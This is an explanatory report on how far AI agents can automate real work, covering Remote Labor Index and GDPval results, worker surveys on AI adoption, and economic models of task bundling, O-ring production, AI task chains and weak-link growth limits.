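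A proof checker can't verify that a theorem means what its author intended. Suppose somebody asks for a proof about every number greater than five and, because of a typo, less than three. No such number exists, so the checker will accept a proof of almost anything about it. A mathematician still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but these may fill only a page even when the proof runs to thousands of lines.

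Most employers can't state what they want nearly that precisely. If a manager asks for a fair summary of a difficult meeting, a program could check its length, its spelling and whether it names everyone who attended. But someone who was at the meeting has to read it to judge whether it is fair.

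## Do models handle whole projects as well as single tasks?

AI models do much worse on whole projects than on well-specified single tasks, although the gap shrank considerably in 2026. On GDPval, which tests single tasks, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 percent of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of entire freelance projects, human judges accepted only 6.3 percent of GPT-5.5's work. They accepted 41.3 percent of the work of Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about seven months later.

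A project is a set of tasks whose results have to fit together. In one project from the index, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. The designer had to read the specifications, rebuild the ring as a 3D model, and produce realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. A designer's job includes many such projects, as well as finding clients and keeping them happy. Success on projects is therefore better evidence than success on single tasks that a model could automate a whole job, but projects are still only part of the job.

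### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Remote Labor Index* from work that people had already done for money. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, mostly to buy samples of their past work, and collected 550 projects. Removing unsuitable ones left 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories used by Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The 23 categories include architecture, game development, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis.

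Each project consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. Half of the projects took the freelancer less than 11.5 hours, but a few took more than 100, which raises the average to 28.9 hours. Prices are similarly uneven, with a median of $200 and an average of $633.

An AI agent (a model that can carry out many steps with software tools) gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

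The judges agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GDPval's experts. High agreement was easy to reach because nearly every project failed in the first round of tests. Two judges who each rejected 97 percent of projects at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and its flaws become harder to see.

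The test leaves out some of the work that would be hardest to hand over, such as tutoring and managing a team. It also leaves out physical work and projects whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. But it also leaves out back-end programming (the parts of a website that visitors don't see), which current models often do well. The automation rate could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for remote work as a whole.

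### From 2.5 to 41 percent in about a year

The best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Date | Best result so far | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

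The October 2026 figure comes from the rankings of Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, and the November one from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version of the model, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 percent.

The failures in the first round were often basic. Mazeika and colleagues judged 45.6 percent of the agents' work to be of poor quality and 35.7 percent to be incomplete, and they found corrupted files in 17.6 percent. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Manus's six successes were worth a total of $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the value of all the projects. Across all the agents, successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

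By July, the failed work looked more professional. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale, described Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for it to pass as finished work.

Some of the improvement came from larger budgets and better tools as well as better models. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from these changes. But employers benefit from better tools as well as better models, so the combined improvement is what matters when they decide whether to use agents.

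Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, estimates that the score has doubled roughly every three months and warns against extending that trend to 2030. The score could double once more, to about 83 percent, but it can't double again because the maximum is 100. The last projects may also be much harder than the first. Still, a forecast that models will complete only a few percent of freelance projects in the near future is already wrong.

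Success on freelance projects also doesn't guarantee success in a particular office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks. None of them, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Does trying a model on a project pay?

Running GPT-5 on a GDPval task cost less than a dollar, but running an agent for hours can cost enough to change the break-even rate. Fable 5 succeeded 15.8 percent of the time. If running it cost the full $150 on a project worth the average $633, it would have to succeed more than 24 percent of the time to save money, even if review were free.

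Fable 5.2 would clear that threshold if it cost the same to run. Trying it on an average project would cost $150 and avoid 41.3 percent of a $633 bill, saving about $111. But trying it on a project at the median price of $200 would lose about $67, so the model would be worth trying only on more expensive projects.

This calculation is rough. The Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most attempts would finish without reaching them, so the average cost was below $150. The automation rate also doesn't count drafts that a freelancer could fix in an hour. The judges spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each project, and they had a professional's version for comparison, which a paying client doesn't have.

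### What makes a project harder than a task?

The same model can score very differently on the two kinds of test.

| Model | On single tasks | On the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% on GDPval | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% on GDPval | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 17.9% |

Models have almost reached the maximum score on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which consists of long programming tasks in open-source software. GDPval's tasks took professionals almost seven hours on average. Since both tests use long tasks, length alone is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

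One difference is that much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the index also asks for video, sound, 3D models and engineering drawings. An agent can write a program that builds a house in 3D without being able to tell whether the house looks right. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures happened because agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking requires looking at the result or trying to use it.

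The software also matters, because designers work by clicking, dragging and looking at the screen, which agents have found harder than typing commands. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8 percent when it controlled a graphical desktop. The difference is only two projects, so it could easily be chance, but it isn't evidence that using a graphical desktop helped.

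The parts of a project also have to agree with each other. Some agents drew a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. Each picture might have passed as a separate task, but no client could use the set. If a model gets each part of a five-part project right 85 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only 44 percent of the time. The same model would therefore score much lower on a test of whole projects than on a test of single tasks.

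#### Missing context

Mazeika and colleagues took the briefs and files from the freelancers who had done the work, and checked that this material contained enough information to finish it, so missing context is not the main reason models fail on the index. Missing context could be a bigger problem in an ordinary workplace, where a manager may write one line and assume the worker knows the rest.

GDPval provides some direct evidence of this. GPT-5 did worse on the same tasks when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts. Like a new employee, the model had to discover information that the longer prompts had included.

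It is unclear how much a short prompt would hurt current models' performance, because the evidence comes from GPT-5, a 2025 model. Newer models may be better at searching files for relevant information, but a search can't find out that a client hates the color green if nobody has written it down.

#### No one to ask

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to people when they built the Remote Labor Index, so an agent can't ask the client about an ambiguous brief as a freelancer could. It has to guess, and it may build several hours of work on the wrong guess.

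Letting the agent ask questions helps only if it notices that something is missing. HiL-Bench, another test in Scale Labs' rankings, measures whether agents notice when they lack information and ask useful questions about it. In October 2026 Meta's Muse Wonder led with a score of 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. Agents can evidently do this fairly often, so a firm that lets them ask may get better results than the index suggests, though it also has to employ somebody who knows the answers.

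### Are longer projects harder for models?

Longer projects in the Remote Labor Index don't seem harder for models than shorter ones. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a human professional and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length.

This is surprising because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer project. Suppose mistakes occur at a constant rate per hour of human work, any mistake ruins the project, and a model completes 20 percent of ten-hour projects. A 30-hour project is like three ten-hour projects in a row, so the model should complete only 0.8 percent of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), a much steeper drop than the results show.

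The main reason is probably that longer and shorter projects also involve different kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and testing a real-time game as examples of work that a skilled professional can do quickly but the models it tested could not do. Some digital art and programming that would take a person hours takes a model minutes.

Errors could still add up within each kind of work. For example, a model might fail at every music transcription project, and complete 60 percent of short programming projects but only 30 percent of long ones. If programming makes up a fifth of the short projects and half of the long ones, and the rest are music transcription, the model completes 12 percent of all short projects and 15 percent of all long ones. Its overall success rate rises with length even though it does worse on longer programming projects.

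Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, and the Center for AI Safety accepts that human completion time is a good guide to difficulty in some fields, such as coding. But across very different kinds of work, the type of project seems to affect how well models do more than its length does.

A model can also stop errors from adding up by finding and fixing them. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 99 percent of the time, it has a 61 percent chance of a flawless result. Correcting nine out of ten mistakes would raise that chance to 95 percent. This may help explain why an agent can finish a long program, which it can run and test, but fail at a short animation, which it can't judge.

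There are too few successes to rule out a moderate effect of length. Fable 5 completed 38 projects, so dividing them into four groups would leave nine or ten successes in each. A few lucky or unlucky results could hide a gentle decline, but they are very unlikely to hide a fall from 20 percent to less than 1 percent, so accumulating errors can't be the only reason long projects are hard.

For an employer, this means that the hours a freelancer quotes are a poor guide to whether a model could do the project instead, though they may be more useful for deciding whether to try one. If success doesn't depend on length, a model that costs $150 to run is as likely to complete a $2,000 project as a $200 one, but would save the employer more on the larger project.

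### What do people hand over at work?

People mostly use AI for parts of their work. The best evidence is a national survey of nearly 14,000 American workers, conducted in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 and reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Each worker saw the ten most important activities in their occupation, according to O*NET, and picked the ones they did, 4.7 on average. Those who used AI then marked which of these it regularly helped with.

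The share of workers who use AI for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a Washington Center for Equitable Growth column about the same survey. The share of tasks that AI helps with is smaller. The distribution of adoption rates across tasks implies an average of about 20 percent, so AI regularly helps with roughly one in five of workers' main tasks.

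Even that figure is an upper limit on how many of these tasks workers knowingly hand over completely, because "help" could mean a whole draft or one suggestion that the worker ignored. The estimate also counts every task equally, whether it takes ten minutes a week or 30 hours. However, the survey could undercount AI use, because workers may not notice AI that is built into software they already use.

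Bick and colleagues call this pattern widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate above 50 percent. The highest rate is 61.3 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

The share of workers who use AI somewhere in their job is higher than the share who use it for any given task, because people in the same occupation use it for different things. Among computer and information research scientists, 87.3 percent use it somewhere in their work. If an occupation had five tasks and each worker had an independent 30 percent chance of using AI on each one, 83 percent of workers would use it for at least one task, even though people would still do most of the tasks without it.

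Concerns about sensitive information seem to keep some workers from using AI. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use it, compared with 61 percent predicted from an exposure score. But 70.9 percent of special education teachers use it, about twice the predicted rate. Their work is mostly face to face, but they also plan lessons and write to parents, and they have more freedom to choose how they do it.

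Adoption will probably deepen. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. This may be because they have learned what it is good for, though some of the difference may arise because the keenest people started first. But among people who use AI for work, the average weekly time spent using it stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026. New users may have lowered the average. Time spent using AI is also becoming a weaker measure of how much work it does, because agents can work for hours while the user does something else.

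#### Why chat logs give a different picture

AI companies also study what people use models for by sorting their conversations into O*NET tasks. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with such data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written materials or documents, but O*NET lists that task for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers.

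The conversations rarely reveal the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks a model to tidy two paragraphs, the classifier labels the task as editing, while the lawyer would say that the model helped draft a contract. The survey is therefore better for finding out in which jobs people use AI. The logs are still useful because they suggest that people often give models pieces of work smaller than any task on O*NET's list.

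Automating such small tasks can still change how people divide their work. In a July 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers reported that a task had moved from a colleague to AI. The colleague may have kept the job and done other work, so this figure doesn't measure layoffs.

*Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients' demand for freelancers was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This shows that some clients who want AI in a project still pay a person to do substantial work on it. Freelancers may not have more work overall, since AI-related projects could be growing while others disappear.

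#### Who steers the code?

In programming, AI can take over much of a task while people stay involved in the larger project. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, the code its products and systems run on. But about 88 percent of code changes needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work.

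The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose an engineer asks for a new feature, rejects the first design, and rewrites 20 of the 1,000 lines that the model produces. AI has written 98 percent of the code, but the change still counts as one that needed a person.

The 88 percent doesn't measure how much of the engineer's time AI saved. Steering could mean typing one sentence or spending a day working out why the feature fails for some users. If the average change used to take an engineer ten hours and now takes one, the same team could make ten times as many changes, or a much smaller team could make the same number, with a person still involved in almost all of them.

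## Why does a job survive when most of its tasks are automated?

A job can survive the automation of most of its tasks because somebody still has to do the rest, and the rest limits how much the job can produce. Suppose a machine takes over, for free, the tasks that fill 80 percent of a worker's week. The other 20 percent can then expand to fill the whole week, so the worker produces five times as much. Making the machine faster or more accurate can't raise output any further, because the worker's own tasks are now the bottleneck. In general:

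maximum output, as a multiple of the old output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of hours automated)

| Share of hours automated | Maximum output per worker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

In some jobs, automating a task can raise a worker's output only a little. The economist Luis Garicano told the writer Yascha Mounk that radiologists spend only 30 percent of their time looking at images. Even free software that read every image perfectly would therefore let each radiologist do at most 43 percent more work.

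Few automated tasks take no human time at all, since people still have to instruct the machine and check its work. If the automated 80 percent of the work becomes four times faster instead of taking no time, 40 hours of work takes 16 hours, and a worker can produce 2.5 times as much instead of five times as much.

The bottleneck keeps the job from disappearing, but some workers may still lose theirs. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a firm whose ten workers go from making one calculator a day each to making ten. The firm keeps all ten workers only if customers buy ten times as many calculators.

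### When qualities multiply

The arithmetic above counts only hours, but in many jobs poor work on one task also spoils the others. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although nearly everything else on board worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after that seal in 1993. In his O-ring production function, the qualities of the steps multiply:

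output = full value × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Each *q* is the quality of one step, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Nine steps at 0.95 each produce 0.95⁹, or 0.63, of the full value. If one of the nine drops to 0.5, the average quality falls only to 0.90, but output falls to 0.33.

Small improvements compound in the same way. Raising all nine steps from 0.95 to 0.99 increases output by 45 percent. Improving a single step also increases output more when the other steps are good. Raising one step from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.33 to output if the other eight are at 0.95, but almost nothing if they are at 0.5.

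In Kremer's theory, different workers do the different steps. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) restates his version, in which a firm's output is its workers' individual outputs multiplied together, so good workers are most valuable alongside other good workers. The same reasoning applies to a person working alongside machines. If a model does eight steps almost perfectly, the person who does the ninth has a large effect on the value of the whole. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert.

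### What the worker does with the freed time

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to the tasks within one worker's job. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task depends on how much time the worker spends on it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. For example, a manager who no longer schedules meetings can prepare more carefully for a difficult negotiation.

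Imas goes through the model's algebra. A worker with *h* hours divides them equally between *n* tasks, and each hour adds *a* to a task's quality. A firm can rent machines that do *k* of the tasks at a fixed quality *θ*. Output is then:

before: (*ah* ÷ *n*)ⁿ

after: *θ*ᵏ × (*ah* ÷ (*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here is the result for a worker with five tasks and a 40-hour week. Quality is scaled so that a task given eight hours has a quality of 1. The machine's quality is also 1, so it does a task exactly as well as the worker did at the start.

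| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 10 | 2.44 | +1.44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.63 | +2.19 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.25 | +1.62 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.00 | −1.25 |
| 5 | none | 1.00 | −4.00 |

Automating the second task adds more than automating the first, because the worker's extra hours improve tasks that have already gotten better. A firm that judged each task separately would miss this. Automating the fourth task lowers output. By then the worker spends 20 hours on each of the last two tasks and does them at a quality of 2.5, so giving one to a machine with a quality of 1 reduces output more than the worker's extra time on the other increases it.

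The table also shows why firms may adopt machines in bundles. Suppose each machine costs 1.7, measured in units of the original output, and the worker's wage doesn't change. One machine adds only 1.44, so the firm would lose money on it. Two machines add 3.63 and cost 3.4, so buying both is profitable. If the machines' quality rises gradually from 0.9, the firm buys none until quality reaches about 0.975, and then buys two at once. Steady technical progress can therefore have no visible effect for years and then cause a sudden change.

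Labor income can rise too. Before automation, the worker's output was worth 1. With two machines it is worth 4.63, or 1.23 after paying for the machines, which leaves 23 percent more for the firm and the worker to divide. How much the worker gets depends partly on how many other people could do the remaining three tasks. Gans adds that wages become harder to predict once the firm could plausibly automate the whole job, because it then has an alternative to paying the worker.

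The size of these gains depends on the model's very generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. Under that assumption, a worker with twice as many hours for all five tasks would produce 32 times as much. A doctor who spends twice as long explaining a result probably doesn't explain it twice as well. If quality rises only with the square root of time, automating the first task raises output by 56 percent instead of 144 percent, and if extra time adds nothing, output doesn't change.

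The assumption also determines how good a machine must be to raise output. Its quality must be above 0.41 if quality is proportional to time, above 0.64 if quality grows with the square root of time, and above 1 if extra time has no benefit. The direction of Gans and Goldfarb's results is therefore more reliable than any particular number.

Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, ran a field experiment with supermarket cashiers who scanned purchases and collected payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payment, which suggests that effort on one task made the other harder. Gong and Png rotated them between the usual job and a version with one task automated, and found that they put more effort into the task they kept. This is good evidence that people redirect their effort when a task is automated. It is weaker evidence that the quality of professional work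 rises, since a cashier's speed is much easier to improve than a lawyer's judgment.

### Why exposure scores can overstate job losses

When three of a job's five tasks are exposed to AI, the employer will need 60 percent fewer workers only if the tasks are independent. In the example above, automating three tasks made the worker's remaining two far more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores that add up exposed tasks will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that better work on one raises the value of the others.

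This conclusion depends on customers wanting better work. A client in a lawsuit may be glad for their lawyer to spend three times as long on strategy. But if patients are satisfied with the care they get, a clinic could use its doctors' freed hours to see more patients instead, and might then need fewer doctors than the exposure score suggests.

Exposure scores can also understate the risk to jobs with few tasks. Imas compares management consultants, who research, analyze data, present, advise and look after clients, with long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive. Consultants have the higher exposure score, but AI can take over their data analysis and still leave them plenty of other work. A truck that drives itself reliably would remove most of the driver's job.

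A firm also has more reason to pay for automating a task if it is the last one left. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one task for a whole department. If workers in the department have 20 tasks of equal length, the firm frees 5 percent of their time, which it may struggle to turn into lower costs. If they have only one task, the firm saves the entire wage bill. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living, so a low average exposure score could hide a large risk. (What happens when a job with many tasks gets down to its last one is a separate problem.)

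Automation can also affect two workers with the same job title differently. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who differ in their skill at each task. When a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks matter more, so workers who are good at them gain relative to workers who were mainly good at the automated task. They project that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average.

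### Bundles that split and bundles that hold

The O-ring model assumes that the tasks stay together in one job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) examines when that is true. In its model, a job has two tasks. AI can either help with one task while a person still does both, or do that task by itself while a person does the other. The firm's choice depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks.

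In a weak bundle, a task can be separated from the rest of the job at low cost. AI takes over that task, the job shrinks to what is left, and workers lose out if demand for the product doesn't grow enough. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI improves the work but a person still provides the whole service.

*The task is not the job*, Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent, contrasts bookkeeping clerks with accountants. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which software can do without knowing much about the client. Accountants interpret tax law for a particular client and sign audits that banks and regulators rely on. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of clerks to fall by 6 percent by 2034 and the number of accountants to grow by 5 percent. In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability that accountants would be automated at 94 percent.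 The bureau's figures are also forecasts and may prove just as wrong.

Garicano argues that tasks can be hard to separate, partly because nobody knows in advance which one will come up. A call about a small billing error can turn into a serious dispute halfway through. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialized AI model for two years. The firm still relied on people to recognize what customers were not saying and to avoid exchanges that might end up on social media. One of its senior managers said that switching between AI and people would cost too much.

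Tasks can also belong together because doing one improves the other. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record will interpret the scan better than one who has seen only the scan. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it may be hard to tell whose mistake caused a problem, so clients and regulators want one person to answer for everything.

Most of these obstacles to splitting up a job can change. Better software could pass a caller to a human agent with an accurate summary of what the caller has said, which would make switching much easier. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs, without automating any of them, by reducing the context lost between workers. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarizes a talk in which Garicano described unbundling,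 rather than automation, as the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes easy, AI does more of the tasks and leaves little of the old jobs. More people can then do the remaining work, so pay falls.

Employers can also divide the remaining tasks in more than one way. Gans imagines a hospital where AI reads the images. The hospital could have a radiologist both consult with other doctors and supervise the model, or it could hire a specialist for each task. The new job might center on a skill that hardly mattered in the old one.

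Gans finds that keeping a job's tasks bundled together can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role whose holders used to do the automated task. For instance, a senior lawyer who reviews documents with AI may keep a complete and interesting job but stop hiring juniors to do the review.

The distinction between strong and weak bundles is useful, but it is easy to apply in hindsight, because one can call a bundle strong if the job survived and weak if it disappeared. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the cost of handing over each task before anyone automated it, then see which jobs firms split up.

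### Why the order of tasks matters

Whether a person keeps a task can also depend on the tasks before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, each of which a person or machine must complete. Its example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings.

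The data scientist could ask an AI model for the report alone and check it. Or the model could find the data, run the analysis and write the report, with the data scientist checking only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps an AI chain. Chaining saves checks, but the whole chain fails if any step in it fails, and the model then has to try again. The expected cost is:

cost of a chain = cost of checking the last step ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

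Each *q* is the chance that the AI gets one step right. The cost is a worker's time, including the time spent writing the instructions, and running the model is free.

Demirer and colleagues use three steps to show how this can change who does what.

| Step | Cost by hand | Cost of one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected AI cost if done alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
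| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, a person should do the first two and AI should do the last, for a total cost of 35.4. But if AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, each attempt costs 4 and succeeds about 26 percent of the time, so the average cost of a success is about 15.6. The person has to check almost four attempts on average, but this still costs much less than doing the first step by hand.

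AI does the middle step, an apparent bottleneck where it fails 70 percent of the time, because leaving that step to a person would break the chain. The step moves to AI only because the expensive first step can move too. If a person did the first step and AI chained only the middle and last steps, the total would be 39.8, which is worse than treating each step separately.

Two workflows can therefore have the same steps and the same exposure score but end up with different amounts of automation. Suppose a workflow has two easy steps and two copies of the hard middle step from the table. Each easy step costs 8 by hand, or 6 per AI attempt with a 70 percent success rate. If easy and hard steps alternate, it is cheapest for a person to do all four, at a cost of 28. If the two easy steps are consecutive, AI can chain them for 12.2 instead of 16 by hand, and the total falls to 24.2.

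The model assumes that checking the final result takes no longer than checking the last step alone, and that the check catches every error. The first assumption can be quite wrong without changing the result. In the three-step example, the check could take more than twice as long before the chain became more expensive than the separate steps. The second assumption matters more, because a polished report can rest on the wrong data and a reader who sees only the report may never notice. Chaining is therefore most attractive where an early mistake causes an obvious failure at the end, as it often does in code.

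Data on actual AI use fit the theory. Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they took the order from business processes documented by practitioners and, separately, had a language model order O*NET's tasks. In both datasets, the steps AI did were next to each other far more often than chance would explain. AI was more likely to do the same kind of step in workflows where it also did the neighboring steps. It also did less in workflows whose exposed steps were scattered than in workflows with the same share of exposed steps close together.

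Neighboring steps often use the same files and software, though, so people may find it convenient to use AI for all of them even if doing so doesn't save any checking. Comparing similar steps across workflows reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

Bottlenecks protect a job less when AI can do a chain of consecutive tasks. AI may take over a hard task that falls between two it does well, while the same task at the end of the workflow stays with a person. In the long run, firms can also reorganize jobs around these chains. Demirer and colleagues find that this could make jobs broader, because AI reduces the skills a broad job requires, or narrower, because AI can make it easier to pass work from one person to another.

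### Weak links in the whole economy

The same argument applies to a whole economy. Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive (recounted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Tasks that computers can't do, which economists call weak links, have limited the gains from that power.

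Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how strong the limit is. Their answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, it can't make up for it at all. If *σ* is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. For tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, making machines infinitely productive at them multiplies output by:

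(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) to the power *σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*)

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all labor, 33% of the economy | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3 and put the gain from automating half of all labor at 18 percent. The second row is their rough stand-in for all cognitive work. The differences between columns matter more than any single entry, because nobody knows *σ* precisely and the largest result in the second row is more than 12 times the smallest.

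There is reasonable evidence that *σ* is below 1. Studies of how easily capital replaces labor mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and *σ* should be lower than that in Jones and Tonetti's model. Computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, that share should have kept rising.

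The formula keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, but workers can move their freed hours to those tasks. At the start of this section, output rose fivefold only because the worker did this. If the employer had sent the worker home for those hours, the machine would have saved wages without adding any output. In *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation, the bottleneck in the whole economy is weaker when people move faster to tasks that machines can't yet do. The table therefore probably understates the gains over any period long enough for people to retrain and change jobs.

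Automation has been important to growth despite weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the American private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's classification of which tasks had been automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

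Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary even more. In the March 2026 version of their paper, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry did, growth keeps accelerating and becomes explosive around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. They call these numbers preliminary.

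Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites growth of 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 percent on the grounds that automation will come sooner than they assume. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links, which economists see as a serious constraint. Both sides could accept the formula and still disagree about how soon *s* will get close to 1.

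### Which jobs have separable tasks?

All of these models except Garicano and colleagues' weak bundle assume that tasks depend on each other, which can happen in two ways that affect jobs differently. Poor work on one task may spoil the others, as in the O-ring model. Or it may be expensive to give one task to somebody else, as in a strong bundle. A task can therefore be essential without belonging to any particular worker's job. The space shuttle *Challenger* needed every part to work, but different companies made the parts.

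| | Cheap to hand over | Expensive to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes stay within one task** | Data entry, routine bookkeeping, order processing | Customer service calls that may turn difficult |
| **Mistakes spoil the whole** | Assembly lines, house building | Signing an audit, leading a negotiation |

In data entry, the exposure score is probably a fairly good guide to job losses. If a clerk enters 99 of 100 records correctly, the firm gets nearly all the value. If software handles 80 of every 100 records, a firm that used to need five clerks needs only one to handle the rest, and customers are unlikely to want five times as many records.

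On an assembly line, every step has to be right, but a firm can replace the worker at one station without changing the others' jobs. That worker loses a job, while the remaining workers may become more valuable. In customer service, a mistake on one call doesn't ruin the next, but somebody has to be available for whatever difficult calls come in. Jobs like the auditor's are the best protected, because one mistake can make the whole report worthless and the person who signs it has to understand how everything fits together.

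How easily a task can be separated from the rest of a job also depends on how employers organize the work and what they know about their staff. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) models workers who know better than their employer which tasks they like. If the employer knows very little about those preferences, tasks can become complements even without a technical connection between them, so automating one makes it more expensive to get people to do the others.

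One practical test of whether a task can be separated from a job is whether firms already buy it from outsiders. Many companies send payroll to a separate firm, and clients on Upwork buy logos and translations one at a time, so those tasks must be fairly easy to separate. Some familiar examples of tightly bundled tasks look weaker by this test. Hospitals sometimes send scans overnight to radiologists elsewhere who never meet the patient. In those cases, reading scans can evidently be separated from talking to patients, although a radiologist still signs the report.

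## Why do firms stop at partial automation?

Even when a task is easy to separate from the rest of a job, a firm may choose to automate only part of the task. Making a system nearly perfect can cost far more than the extra labor it saves, so it can be cheaper to buy a good system and pay people to finish the work. Firms also face other costs, such as reorganizing their staff, getting legal permission and paying for mistakes.

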